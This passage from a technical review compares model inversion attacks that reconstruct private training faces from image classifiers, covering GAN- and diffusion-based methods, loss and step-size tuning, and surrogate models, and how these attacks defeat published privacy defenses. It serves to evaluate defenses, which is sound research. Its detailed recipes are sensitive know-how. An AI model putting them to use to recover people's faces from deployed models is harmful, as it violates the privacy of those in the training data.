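where $T_k(x)$ is the target model's probability for class $k$ and $p_D(k \mid x)$ is the discriminator's. To predict these labels, the discriminator has to pick up the features that the target model uses. The generator then learns to match the discriminator's internal features, so it learns to reproduce the same details. A further term rewards the generator for images that the target model classifies with confidence, since private photographs usually get confident predictions too.

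KED-MI also changes the search by fitting a normal distribution of latent vectors for each person, $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The attacker adjusts the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$, and can then draw any number of different images of the person.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of KED-MI separately on a CelebA classifier where GMI reached 21% attack accuracy. The two changes to the generator's training raised accuracy to 43%, the new search alone raised it to 47%, and all three together raised it to 72%. Better generator training therefore accounts for only about half of KED-MI's advantage.

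The labels improved attack accuracy in an experiment with handwritten digits. The target model was trained on the digits 0 to 4, while the attacker's public images contained only 5 to 9. When GMI attacked the class "0", it tended to generate a 6, which the target model classified as 0 because it had no class for 6. KED-MI generated recognizable zeros, although its generator had not been trained on any. Across the five digits, attack accuracy was 8% for GMI and 68% for KED-MI.

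PLG-MI, the attack in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023), gives each class its own search space, whereas KED-MI searches one space for all classes. For every private class, the attacker picks the $n$ public images that the target model scores highest for that class and gives them the class as a pseudo-label. The attacker then trains a conditional GAN on these images, with a generator that takes a class index as well as a latent vector $z$. To attack class 417, they set the index to 417 and search over $z$. The search starts among faces that share features with the target person, at least as far as the target model can distinguish them.

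On 64 by 64 pixel FaceScrub images, Qiu and colleagues measured attack accuracies of 15% for GMI, 40% for KED-MI and 99.8% for PLG-MI. PLG-MI's accuracy overstates the quality of its images. At 224 by 224 pixels, PLG-MI and PPA had similar attack accuracies, 92.6% and 91.3%, but PLG-MI's FID was 118 and PPA's was 46 (lower is better). PLG-MI's images of each person were also nearly identical to one another. Recall, which measures how much of the private photographs' variety the reconstructions cover, was 0.002 for PLG-MI and 0.32 for PPA. In a survey, 160 people picked the reconstructions that looked most like a person's real photographs, choosing 33% of PLG-MI's images and 56% of PPA's.

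KED-MI and PLG-MI both use the target model to train their generators, before the search begins. The attacker therefore needs a new generator for every target, and a defense that distorts the model's scores also distorts the labels used to train the generator. This may be why PLG-MI produced such poor images against NegLS.

### A ready-made generator

*Plug & Play Attacks* (PPA; Struppek et al., 2022) uses StyleGAN2, a high-quality image generator that other researchers had already trained on public faces. The attacker can reuse the same generator against any face classifier, whatever private dataset the classifier was trained on.

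StyleGAN2 has two parts. A mapping network turns the random vector $z$ into a second vector $w$, and a synthesis network turns $w$ into an image. PPA searches over $w$, whose entries tend to control separate visible features, so the attacker can change one feature without disturbing the others too much. The attack then has three stages:

1. The attacker generates a large number of random faces and keeps the ones that the target model scores highest for that class.
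2. They optimize the $w$ behind each of these faces. Before each image reaches the target model, they apply a random transformation to it, such as a slight crop.
3. They transform the finished images again and keep those whose scores stay high.

The transformations help filter out images that merely fool the target model, because a fragile pattern of pixels usually stops fooling it when the image shifts or changes size, while a feature such as a distinctive nose remains recognizable.

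PPA also leaves out the discriminator term. Struppek and colleagues argue that a discriminator pulls images toward the public photographs and so keeps the attack from approaching the private ones.

Even with StyleGAN2, a good deal of noise remains in the gradient. Peng and colleagues' add-on, AlignMI, averages the gradient over 50 altered copies of the image at every step. This tends to cancel the noise and keep the directions that the copies share. On an undefended ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, PPA's attack accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.8% when the copies differed by random pixel noise, and to 93.8% when they differed by crops, flips and small rotations. The attack took about one and a half times as long, and up to three times as long on other networks. All three runs used the same generator and target model, so standard PPA had failed to recover information that its generator could express.

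### Searching inside the generator

PPA can only produce faces that correspond to some $w$. If the target person has an unusual combination of features, there may be no $w$ that produces a good likeness. IF-GMI, which Qiu, Fang and colleagues introduced in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (2024), gives the attacker more freedom with the same StyleGAN2.

The synthesis network builds an image in stages, through a chain of blocks $G_1, \dots, G_m$. Each block passes a large set of intermediate features $h_i$ to the next. In PPA, the attacker adjusts $w$ and every $h_i$ follows from it. In IF-GMI, the attacker also adjusts the intermediate features themselves:

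$$h_i^* = \arg\min_{h_i} \; L_{\text{id}}\big(f(G_m \circ \cdots \circ G_{i+1}(h_i)),\, c\big)$$

The blocks after $i$ still turn the features into an image, so the result usually remains a face. But $h_i$ can now take values that no $w$ would have produced. In terms of the alignment score, the attacker can move in more directions, so more of the useful gradient survives. The danger is that more of the noise survives too, because the remaining blocks filter the gradient less strictly than the whole generator does.

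The extra freedom should matter most when the public images are very different from the private ones. Qiu and colleagues tested this on an undefended ResNet-152 trained on CelebA. They gave each attack public photographs from FFHQ, then images from MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum of Art.

| Attack | Attack accuracy, FFHQ | Attack accuracy, MetFaces | FaceNet distance, FFHQ | FaceNet distance, MetFaces |
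|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 5.0% | 0.8% | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| KED-MI | 17.4% | 0.2% | 1.11 | 1.56 |
| PLG-MI | 95.3% | 12.6% | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| PPA | 93.6% | 46.3% | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| IF-GMI | 98.6% | 93.4% | 0.61 | 0.77 |

With photographs, the attack accuracies of PLG-MI, PPA and IF-GMI are within about five points of each other. With painted faces, PLG-MI almost stops working and PPA loses half its accuracy, while IF-GMI loses five points. GMI, KED-MI and PLG-MI train their own generators, so the small number of artworks lowers their accuracy in addition to the painted style. PPA and IF-GMI both use StyleGAN2, so the gap between them is better evidence for the value of intermediate features than IF-GMI's lead over the other attacks.

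An attacker's lack of suitable photographs therefore gives a defender little protection. The result also weakens any defense test that relies on a mismatch between public and private images. For example, TL-DMI had looked much stronger against KED-MI when the attacker's public images came from FFHQ rather than CelebA. Part of that difference may be due to the limits of KED-MI's generator.

IF-GMI is not always the stronger attack. On an undefended FaceScrub ResNet-152, Qiu and colleagues measured 91.3% attack accuracy for PPA and 81.5% for IF-GMI. Participants in the survey also preferred PPA's images, choosing 56% of them and 42% of IF-GMI's. However, IF-GMI's images were closer to the target by FaceNet distance, at 0.71 compared with 0.77 for PPA. Smith and colleagues attacked the same architecture on the same dataset and found 82.3% accuracy for PPA and 97.6% for IF-GMI. Qiu and colleagues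 ran both attacks in their own toolbox, while Smith and colleagues used the original code where they could, so differences in implementation may explain part of the conflict. IF-GMI does not seem to need more computing time than PPA, as it took 83 seconds per class in the toolbox and PPA took 124.

### Retrained generators and diffusion models

Pseudo-private data guided model inversion (PPDG-MI) changes the generator itself after a first round of attack, whereas IF-GMI changes how the attacker uses a finished generator. Peng and colleagues, who published PPDG-MI in 2024, describe it as a way to narrow the gap between the public images and the private ones. The attacker runs an existing attack such as PPA, collects the best reconstructions, and fine-tunes the generator on them as if they were private photographs. The attacker then searches again with the new generator, which produces similar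 faces more readily.

Fine-tuning helps the attack if the first round recovers a person's features even roughly, because it makes them easier to find in the next round. But if a defense has led the first round to the wrong face, fine-tuning will bring the generator closer to that face. PPDG-MI should therefore be most useful against defenses that weaken an attack without leading it to the wrong face.

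*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) compares seven published defenses with the paper's own training method, AT-AT, which steers a classifier toward features that people cannot see. AT-AT leaked less than the seven defenses, at higher test accuracy, under all three attacks tested (PPDG-MI, PPA and IF-GMI). Because PPDG-MI changes the generator, this result shows that AT-AT's advantage does not depend on the attacker leaving the generator unchanged.

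Other researchers have replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. *DiffMI* (2025) presents an attack that adjusts the latent vector of a ready-made diffusion model and needs no training for each target. It did better than earlier attacks without target-specific training and came close to attacks that use it.

DiffMI targets systems that, unlike the classifiers discussed so far, have no fixed set of classes. They convert a face into an embedding, a list of features that the system compares with stored lists to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The attack succeeded against several such systems, including some designed to resist inversion. *DiffMI* suggests that being very good at matching identities may itself make a system vulnerable. The attack's success shows that a diffusion model can overcome some protections for embeddings,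 but it is weaker evidence about MID, NegLS and the other classifier defenses, which protect a different kind of output.

### The same defended models under PPA and IF-GMI

Smith and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the generator affects defenses. They ran PPA and IF-GMI, each with its standard loss and settings, against the same set of ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub. Both attacks used the same StyleGAN2, trained on FFHQ, and targeted 100 people.

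| Defense | Attack accuracy, PPA | Attack accuracy, IF-GMI | FaceNet distance, PPA | FaceNet distance, IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 97.6% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 93.5% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 77.4% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 63.3% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 38.3% | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 51.2% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Weakened skip connections | 34.3% | 34.0% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
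| MID | 39.1% | 38.0% | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 8.7% | 1.22 | 1.27 |

MIDRE lost the most protection. Fewer than half of the reconstructions from the MIDRE model succeeded under PPA, but more than three quarters did under IF-GMI. The IF-GMI reconstructions were also much closer to the private photographs, with a lower FaceNet distance than PPA's reconstructions from the undefended model. BiDO had offered little protection against PPA and offered almost none against IF-GMI.

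IF-GMI more than doubled attack accuracy against TL-DMI, but it also did better against the undefended model. The gap in attack accuracy between the two models shrank only from 67 percentage points to 59, so TL-DMI kept most of its relative protection. Still, a developer who relied on the earlier 15.1% figure would have underestimated the leakage by more than half.

The Trap-MID result is harder to interpret because attack accuracy rose by 23 points while the average FaceNet distance stayed the same. IF-GMI may have produced more recognizable faces in some cases and worse ones in others. Attack accuracy counts successes, so it can rise even if a few very poor images keep the average distance from falling.

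IF-GMI gained little or nothing against RoLSS, weakened skip connections, MID and NegLS. All four interfere with the gradients as they pass back through the target model. RoLSS and weakened skip connections reduce the direct path, MID adds random noise at an intermediate layer, and NegLS makes successive gradients point in conflicting directions. A richer generator cannot correct a gradient that is unreliable when it reaches the generator, and it may pass on more of the noise if it filters less strictly. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but Smith and colleagues did not test it directly.

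It would be easy to conclude that MID and NegLS withstand better generators. Torp and colleagues had run the same two attacks on more networks, however, and their results for these two defenses vary widely:

| Target model | NegLS, PPA | NegLS, IF-GMI | MID, PPA | MID, IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 16.0% | 14.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | 64.9% | 93.2% | 71.4% | 77.6% |
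| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 34.0% | 55.4% | 47.4% | 72.8% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 66.7% | 95.3% | 38.6% | 55.0% |

Only the ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, the combination behind the best-known NegLS result, resisted the change of attack. On both ResNet-18 models, more than 90% of IF-GMI's reconstructions succeeded against NegLS, about as many as usually succeed with no defense. Smith and colleagues reused Torp and colleagues' MID models, so the two studies are not independent evidence about MID. However, Smith and colleagues trained their own NegLS model for FaceScrub, which makes the low attack success rate against NegLS on ResNet-152 more convincing.

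The ResNet-152 model may still hold as much information about faces as the undefended model. Smith and colleagues computed alignment scores during standard PPA attacks, and the NegLS model scored 0.22, higher than the undefended model's 0.14. When they plotted its pixel gradients, the eyes, nose and mouth were clearly visible. The generator therefore had useful directions to follow, but the attack still failed to reach the right face. This suggests that the problem is how PPA and IF-GMI follow the gradient, which depends on their loss function and step size.

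## Attacks with a different loss function and step size

An attack's loss function determines the direction of each step through the generator's latent space, and its learning rate determines the step's length. PPA's designers chose both settings for ordinary classifiers, and most later tests of defenses used the same ones. Smith and colleagues changed only these two settings, keeping the same defended models, StyleGAN2 generator and number of steps, so the retuned attack takes about as much computing time as the standard one.

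### Why PPA uses the Poincaré loss

A classifier computes a raw score (a logit) $o_j$ for each class $j$ and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{o_j} / \sum_k e^{o_k}$. Earlier attacks such as GMI minimize the cross-entropy $-\log p_c$ for the targeted class $c$. The gradient of this loss with respect to $o_c$ is $p_c - 1$, which approaches zero as the model becomes confident in class $c$.

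In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek and colleagues argue that this makes the result depend too much on the starting face. Most visible changes happen while the probability is still low. Once the model is confident, the search nearly stops, even if the jaw or hairline still doesn't match the target's.

They replaced cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, where distances grow very quickly toward the edge of a ball of radius 1. The attack divides the raw scores by the sum of their absolute values, which gives a vector $u$ inside the ball. It compares $u$ with a vector $v$ that is 0.9999 for the targeted class and 0 for every other class:

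$$L_{\text{Poincaré}} = \text{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert u \rVert^2)(1 - \lVert v \rVert^2)}\right)$$

Suppose a model distinguishes 530 people, and the targeted person has a raw score of 5 while the other 529 scores are +1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers. The model's probability for the target is then about 15%. If the attack raises the target's score to 20, the probability exceeds 99.999%, and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks from −0.85 to about −0.000002. The gradient of the Poincaré loss changes only from −0.0037 to −0.0035. This loss depends on the target's share of the total absolute score, which is still under 4%, so the attack still has much room to improve.

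On an undefended ResNeSt-101 classifier for FaceScrub, PPA's attack accuracy was 94.0% with the Poincaré loss and 76.0% with cross-entropy. Struppek and colleagues tried three learning rates for cross-entropy, up to 0.01, and reported the best result. They warned against much higher rates because at 0.05 or 0.1 many searches overshot and produced unrealistic faces. Qiu and colleagues later compared several losses in PPA on an undefended ResNet-152 and found that the Poincaré loss did best when the attack used only the target model.

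The Poincaré loss therefore had good support on ordinary models, but in the example above, its value falls only from 9.89 to 9.83 while the model goes from uncertain to nearly certain. The PLG-MI paper, *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, found the same in real attacks and noted that an almost constant loss makes it hard to judge the search's progress. PLG-MI's own loss, which falls as the target's raw score rises further above the highest other score, outperformed both alternatives in that attack.

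### Cross-entropy with negative smoothing

Smith and colleagues tested two replacements for the Poincaré loss. One is ordinary cross-entropy. The other borrows the negatively smoothed labels of the NegLS defense and uses them in the attack. Both have the form

$$L_\alpha = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} q_j \log p_j, \qquad q_c = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad q_j = \frac{\alpha}{C} \;\text{ for } j \neq c$$

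where $C$ is the number of classes. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy, and Smith and colleagues set $\alpha = -0.05$ for the smoothed version.

To find the gradient, write each log-probability as $\log p_j = o_j - \log \sum_k e^{o_k}$. The entries of $q$ add up to 1, so the loss becomes

$$L_\alpha = \log \sum_k e^{o_k} - \sum_j q_j\, o_j$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $o_c$ is $p_c$, and the derivative of the second sum is $q_c$. Therefore

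$$\frac{\partial L_\alpha}{\partial o_c} = p_c - q_c = p_c - \left(1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}\right)$$

With 530 classes and $\alpha = -0.05$, $q_c$ is about 1.050. When the target's probability is 0.99, the gradient on its score is about −0.060 with negative smoothing and −0.010 with cross-entropy. At 0.9999, the gradients are −0.050 and −0.0001, a ratio of 500. As in NegLS training, the gradient with negative smoothing never disappears, so the search keeps moving at high confidence.

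The formula also shows what the search pursues at that point. When $p_c$ is close to 1, the first term of the loss is approximately $o_c$, and the whole loss reduces to

$$L_{-0.05} \approx -0.05\,\big(o_c - \bar{o}\big)$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the average raw score over all classes. The attack keeps widening the gap between the targeted person's score and the average. In this respect it resembles PLG-MI's loss, which uses the highest competing score instead of the average. Neither loss has a natural stopping point, so the attack relies on the generator and on PPA's random crops to keep the images realistic.

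### A larger step size

Smith and colleagues also raised the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05. PPA uses the optimizer Adam, which divides each entry's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so each step moves an entry of the latent vector by at most about the learning rate, however large the gradient. Standard PPA first lowers the rate after 30 steps, when an entry can have moved by at most about 0.15. The retuned attack first lowers it after 20 steps, when an entry can have moved by up to about 1.

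Larger steps give the attack a better chance of leaving the area around a poor starting face. Smith and colleagues suggest that some defenses create false solutions where a search with small steps gets stuck, and that larger steps may carry the search past them. Reducing the step size earlier and more often, after steps 20, 30 and 40, should then limit the overshooting that PPA's designers warned about.

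Adam rescales gradients, so a gradient six times as large does not produce a step six times as long. Negative smoothing probably helps for two other reasons. First, Adam adds a small constant to its divisor, so it cannot fully compensate for extremely small gradients, which cross-entropy often produces because a NegLS model is so confident. Second, the gradient of the smoothed loss points in a somewhat different direction, toward a wider gap between the target class and all the others.

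Smith and colleagues call the two retuned attacks C-LR, with cross-entropy, and N-LR, with negative smoothing. Both use the higher learning rate.

### Results on FaceScrub

The study covers 13 ways of training the target model. These include the defenses already described, an undefended baseline, MixUp, which trains on blends of two photographs and their labels, and two strengths of adversarial training, which trains on images with small worst-case changes. Developers use both methods to improve a classifier's generalization or robustness, rather than to protect privacy. For each of the 13, Smith and colleagues tested models for FaceScrub and CelebA with two architectures, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. They trained some of the models and took the rest from Torp and colleagues. They ran standard PPA, C-LR and N-LR against 100 people per model, for 156 combinations in all.

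The table shows attack accuracy for ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub.

| Target model | Standard PPA | C-LR | N-LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 86.1% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 57.5% | 87.6% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 42.1% | 70.4% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 69.2% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Weakened skip connections | 34.3% | 44.2% | 49.2% |
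| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 36.7% | 45.9% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Weaker adversarial training | 67.6% | 71.7% | 84.2% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 54.5% | 63.2% |

Results changed the most for NegLS. Attack accuracy rose by a factor of 6.6, and FaceNet distance fell from 1.22 to 0.80, slightly below the 0.81 that standard PPA reached on the undefended model. By that measure, the retuned attack's likenesses were as good as those standard PPA produced without a defense, so the NegLS model's weights still contained the information needed to produce them. Across both datasets, at least one retuned attack beat standard PPA on 25 of the 26 ResNet-152 models. The exception was the FaceScrub model trained with AT-AT, the method of Torp and colleagues.

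A fixed attack can make a model seem much less vulnerable than it is. Standard PPA had an attack accuracy of 48.8% against the MixUp model, while C-LR reached 90.6%. The MixUp model also had a test accuracy of 97.1%, compared with 94.3% for the undefended model. With only the PPA result, MixUp could have been published as a defense that nearly halves leakage and makes the classifier more accurate.

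A before-and-after figure for a defended model can also mislead, because the retuned attack recovers more from the undefended model too. Trap-MID's 87.3% under N-LR is higher than the undefended model's 82.3% under standard PPA, but that comparison mixes two attacks. Under N-LR the undefended model reaches 96.9%, so Trap-MID still prevents some reconstructions. The fair measure is the gap between the defended and undefended models under the same attack:

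| Defense | Gap under standard PPA | Gap under N-LR |
|---|---|---|
| NegLS | 72 points | 28 points |
| TL-DMI | 67 points | 51 points |
| Weakened skip connections | 48 points | 48 points |
| MID | 43 points | 41 points |
| Trap-MID | 42 points | 10 points |
| MIDRE | 37 points | 27 points |
| RoLSS | 35 points | 34 points |
| BiDO | 7 points | 9 points |

Most of the apparent protection from NegLS and Trap-MID disappeared under the retuned attack. Attack accuracy against MID, RoLSS and weakened skip connections rose by about 15 to 17 points, but their gaps to the undefended model barely changed, because the retuned attack works better against that model too. Part of these three defenses' advantage may come from lower test accuracy, which was only 86.9% for the model with weakened skip connections.

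### Which change matters

C-LR and N-LR differ only in their loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of negative smoothing. N-LR beat C-LR by 30 points against BiDO. C-LR, which combines cross-entropy with large steps, did worse than standard PPA against BiDO and slightly worse against MIDRE. PPA's designers were therefore partly right to warn about this combination, but negative smoothing made the large steps useful.

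C-LR, which combines cross-entropy with a higher learning rate, was already a large improvement against NegLS before negative smoothing added another 22 points. Struppek and colleagues had earlier tried the two changes separately on a NegLS model, reaching 23.6% with cross-entropy and 19.4% with the higher learning rate. C-LR reached 46.7%. Its gain of 36 points is more than twice the 14-point sum of the separate gains, though the figures are only roughly comparable because the studies trained separate models and used different learning rate schedules.

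The NegLS study repeated its measurement of successive gradients with cross-entropy and found their directions just as unstable as with the Poincaré loss. This also helps explain why changing the loss alone was not enough, since a search with small steps would still tend to zigzag near its starting face.

The pattern differs for Trap-MID, where C-LR and N-LR reached almost the same attack accuracy, 85.1% and 87.3%. Preventing the gradient from vanishing at high confidence therefore adds little, and the gain must come mainly from the larger steps, from dropping the Poincaré loss, or from both. Smith and colleagues did not test the Poincaré loss at the higher learning rate, which would have distinguished these explanations. One plausible explanation is that small steps leave the search near one of the planted triggers, while larger steps carry it past. The retuned attack uses no knowledge of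 the triggers.

Trap-MID also shows that an attacker's gradients can look useless when they are not. During standard PPA, plots of the defended model's gradients were sparse and contained little that resembled a face. The alignment score was 0.01, compared with 0.14 for the undefended model. The retuned attack still succeeded. Gradients depend on the loss and on the faces the search passes through, so gradients from a search that went toward a decoy provide little evidence about what another search would find.

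### Other architectures and CelebA

The gains on FaceScrub also appeared on DenseNet-169, but the CelebA results were less consistent. Each cell below gives attack accuracy under standard PPA, then under N-LR.

| Target model | FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 | CelebA, ResNet-152 | CelebA, DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.0% → 97.8% | 45.9% → 69.5% | 50.3% → 67.4% |
| NegLS | 20.8% → 83.9% | 34.0% → 35.9% | 52.8% → 61.1% |
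| Trap-MID | 52.9% → 84.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% | 19.8% → 27.3% |
| TL-DMI | 29.4% → 67.4% | 28.1% → 51.3% | 15.1% → 37.7% |
| MID | 59.5% → 82.6% | 47.4% → 78.1% | 41.9% → 64.8% |
| MIDRE | 42.8% → 65.1% | 16.7% → 25.8% | 15.8% → 20.4% |

On the FaceScrub DenseNet-169, NegLS lost nearly all its protection. FaceNet distance under N-LR was 0.71 for the NegLS model and 0.70 for the undefended one. On the CelebA ResNet-152, N-LR raised attack accuracy against NegLS by only two points, which could be chance, and C-LR lowered it to 25.0%. N-LR raised accuracy against the undefended model by 24 points, so the gap between the two models widened from 12 points to 34. Judged only by these attacks, NegLS looks like a better defense on CelebA after the attack is retuned than before.

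Such a NegLS model probably leaks more than N-LR could extract, because IF-GMI reached 55.4% against Torp and colleagues' model of the same kind, where standard PPA had also stopped at 34.0%. The drop under C-LR suggests that a tenfold increase in the learning rate may be too large for this model. Smith and colleagues did not try a smaller increase.

MID did worse than no defense on the CelebA ResNet-152 under N-LR. 78.1% of reconstructions from the MID model succeeded, compared with 69.5% from the undefended model, even though the MID model was less accurate on new photographs (80.2% against 84.5%). Under standard PPA, the two models' attack success rates were within two percentage points of each other.

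Some of the improvement on CelebA may make up for a weak baseline. Standard PPA succeeded 45.9% of the time against Smith and colleagues' undefended ResNet-152, while PPA's designers had reported 80.6% for the same architecture and dataset. Even N-LR, at 69.5%, is below that. Smith and colleagues used a different target model and evaluator, and ran 50 optimization steps where the designers ran 70 for CelebA. A weak baseline cannot explain the NegLS result on FaceScrub, where the designers themselves measured only 14.3% with standard PPA.

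### The same changes in IF-GMI

Smith and colleagues made the same two changes to IF-GMI and ran it on the FaceScrub ResNet-152 models. The last column shows the best result from any of the three PPA variants.

| Target model | Standard IF-GMI | IF-GMI with C-LR | IF-GMI with N-LR | Best PPA variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.6% | 78.1% | 90.8% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 93.5% | 45.7% | 79.7% | 87.6% |
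| MIDRE | 77.4% | 30.8% | 60.0% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | 63.3% | 56.8% | 59.4% | 87.3% |
| RoLSS | 51.2% | 49.4% | 54.6% | 63.1% |
| TL-DMI | 38.3% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 45.9% |
| MID | 38.0% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 59.0% |
| Weakened skip connections | 34.0% | 35.0% | 39.9% | 49.2% |
| NegLS | 8.7% | 29.7% | 53.2% | 69.2% |

The changes that had strengthened PPA made IF-GMI weaker against most models. C-LR cut IF-GMI's attack accuracy against BiDO by more than half. N-LR improved the attack on only three of the 13 models, all with defenses that interfere with gradients: NegLS, RoLSS and the one with weakened skip connections. Attack accuracy again rose by far the most against NegLS, from 8.7% to 53.2%, and the FaceNet distance fell from 1.27 to 0.88.

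Large steps may hurt IF-GMI because it adjusts the generator's intermediate features, and many settings of those features do not give realistic faces. To preserve image quality, *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, which introduced the attack, limits how far the features can move. A tenfold larger step could lead the search away from realistic faces before that limit stops it. Smith and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they expect trying several learning rates to work better than a fixed tenfold increase.

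The best attack therefore depends on the defense. Standard IF-GMI recovered the most from BiDO and MIDRE, N-LR with PPA recovered the most from NegLS, Trap-MID and TL-DMI, and C-LR with PPA recovered the most from MID. Testing NegLS with only the standard versions of both attacks would have shown at most 10.5% leakage. Using N-LR with IF-GMI against every defense would underestimate the leakage from MIDRE by 17 points.

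Researchers can choose the strongest variant for each model because they have the private photographs and can train an evaluator on them. A real attacker has no such score. With PPA this hardly matters, since N-LR was the best variant or within four points of it for every ResNet-152 model on both datasets. With IF-GMI, a wrong guess would weaken the attack much more. Defenders still should not count on a wrong guess, because an attacker can run several variants and compare the faces they produce.

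Smith and colleagues tried only two new losses and one new learning rate, so even their highest figures are lower bounds on leakage. A sound test has to tune the loss and learning rate together for each combination of attack and defense, and also for each attack on the undefended model.

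## Attacks guided by surrogate copies of the target model

Even after retuning the loss and step size, the attacker still relies on a single network, which can classify an image as the target person even when the image doesn't resemble them. In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues call this a form of overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model learns the noise in a fixed set of training images and does badly on new ones. In model inversion, the network is fixed and the attacker optimizes the image, which can end up fitting random quirks in the network's weights instead of the person's features. A second classifier trained on the same people should then fail to recognize the person in the image.

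Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,500 faces that KED-MI had reconstructed from a CelebA classifier. For 26.7% of them, the identity loss was low on the target model but high on a second network trained on the same private photographs. Some of these cases may be errors by the second network, but the result suggests that a sizable share of the reconstructions had overfit the target model.

The LOMMA attack improves an existing attack, such as GMI or KED-MI, by adding a new identity loss (logit maximization) and a set of surrogate models (model augmentation).

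### The logit loss

Let $a$ be the list of features that the target model computes just before its last layer, and $w_k$ the last layer's weights for class $k$. The raw score for that class is $a^\top w_k$. Cross-entropy can fall because this score rises or because the scores of other classes drop. Both improve classification, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that only the first brings the image closer to the person. They treat $w_k$ as a stand-in for the features of that person's training photographs, so the attack should concentrate on raising $a^\top w_k$:

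$$L_{\text{logit}} = -a^\top w_k + \lambda\,\lVert a - a_{\text{reg}} \rVert^2$$

The second term is needed because the attack could otherwise raise the score indefinitely by making all the features larger. The attacker draws $a_{\text{reg}}$ from a normal distribution fitted to the target model's features for 5,000 public images. (The paper's main text puts a logarithm in front of the raw score and its supplement leaves it out. Both versions reward a higher score.)

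The gradients with respect to $a$ show how the two losses differ:

$$\nabla_a L_{\text{CE}} = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_k, \qquad \nabla_a L_{\text{logit}} = -w_k + 2\lambda\,(a - a_{\text{reg}})$$

The cross-entropy gradient approaches zero as the model's probability $p_k$ approaches 1, whatever the features are. The logit gradient is zero only at $a = a_{\text{reg}} + w_k / 2\lambda$, which is a typical public face shifted toward the target person. The logit loss therefore has a natural stopping point, unlike the negatively smoothed loss of Smith and colleagues.

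The regularizer matters less than the change of objective. On one CelebA classifier, changing the objective alone ($\lambda = 0$) raised KED-MI's attack accuracy from 80.5% to 90.3%, and adding the regularizer with $\lambda = 1$ raised it to 92.5%. With $\lambda = 10$, accuracy fell to 85.8%, although those reconstructions were the closest to the private photographs in the evaluator's features.

### Averaging over surrogates

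The second remedy borrows from data augmentation, in which developers reduce ordinary overfitting by adding varied training images. Here the attacker adds varied networks. They run public photographs through the target model, record its outputs, and train several surrogates to give the same outputs. This technique, knowledge distillation, needs no private photographs. The attack then minimizes the average identity loss over the target $f$ and $N$ surrogates $f_i$:

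$$L_{\text{aug}} = \frac{1}{N+1}\left(L_{\text{id}}(f) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{id}}(f_i)\right)$$

Suppose an image exploits a quirk of the target model and has a loss of 0.003 on it, but a loss of 4 on each of three surrogates. Its average loss is about 3. A real likeness with a loss of 0.2 on all four networks has a much lower average, although the first image has the lower loss on the target model alone.

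The surrogates have different architectures from the target, so they are less likely to share its quirks. The choice of architecture seems to matter at least as much as the number of surrogates. For KED-MI with cross-entropy, one surrogate raised attack accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% and four related ones raised it to 85.9%, while three DenseNets raised it to 89.1%. These differences are not much larger than the variation in each result. Three surrogates made reconstruction take about 1.7 times as long with GMI and KED-MI, while the logit loss added no time.

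### The original results, including BiDO

Nguyen and colleagues attacked the HSIC version of BiDO but did not test MID. The table gives attack accuracy for VGG-16 classifiers trained on 64 by 64 pixel CelebA images. For the BiDO rows, they distilled the surrogates from the defended model.

| Attack and target | Original attack | With logit loss | With surrogates | With both (LOMMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
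| GMI, undefended | 19.1% | 69.7% | 51.7% | 77.6% |
| GMI, BiDO | 5.2% | 55.8% | 23.9% | 62.1% |
| KED-MI, undefended | 74.0% | 89.1% | 82.0% | 90.3% |
| KED-MI, BiDO | 42.8% | 64.3% | 49.3% | 70.5% |

With LOMMA, GMI recovered more than three times as many faces from the BiDO model as the original GMI recovered from the undefended one. The paper concludes that BiDO is rather ineffective against LOMMA. That is a fair description of how much the model leaks, but BiDO still gave some protection compared with no defense. Adding LOMMA shrank the gap between the defended and undefended models from 31 points to 20 for KED-MI, but widened it slightly for GMI, from 14 points to 16.

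The logit loss accounts for most of the improvement in all four rows. On another CelebA classifier, however, the surrogates raised GMI's accuracy from 27.1% to 74.1%, while the logit loss raised it only to 61.7%.

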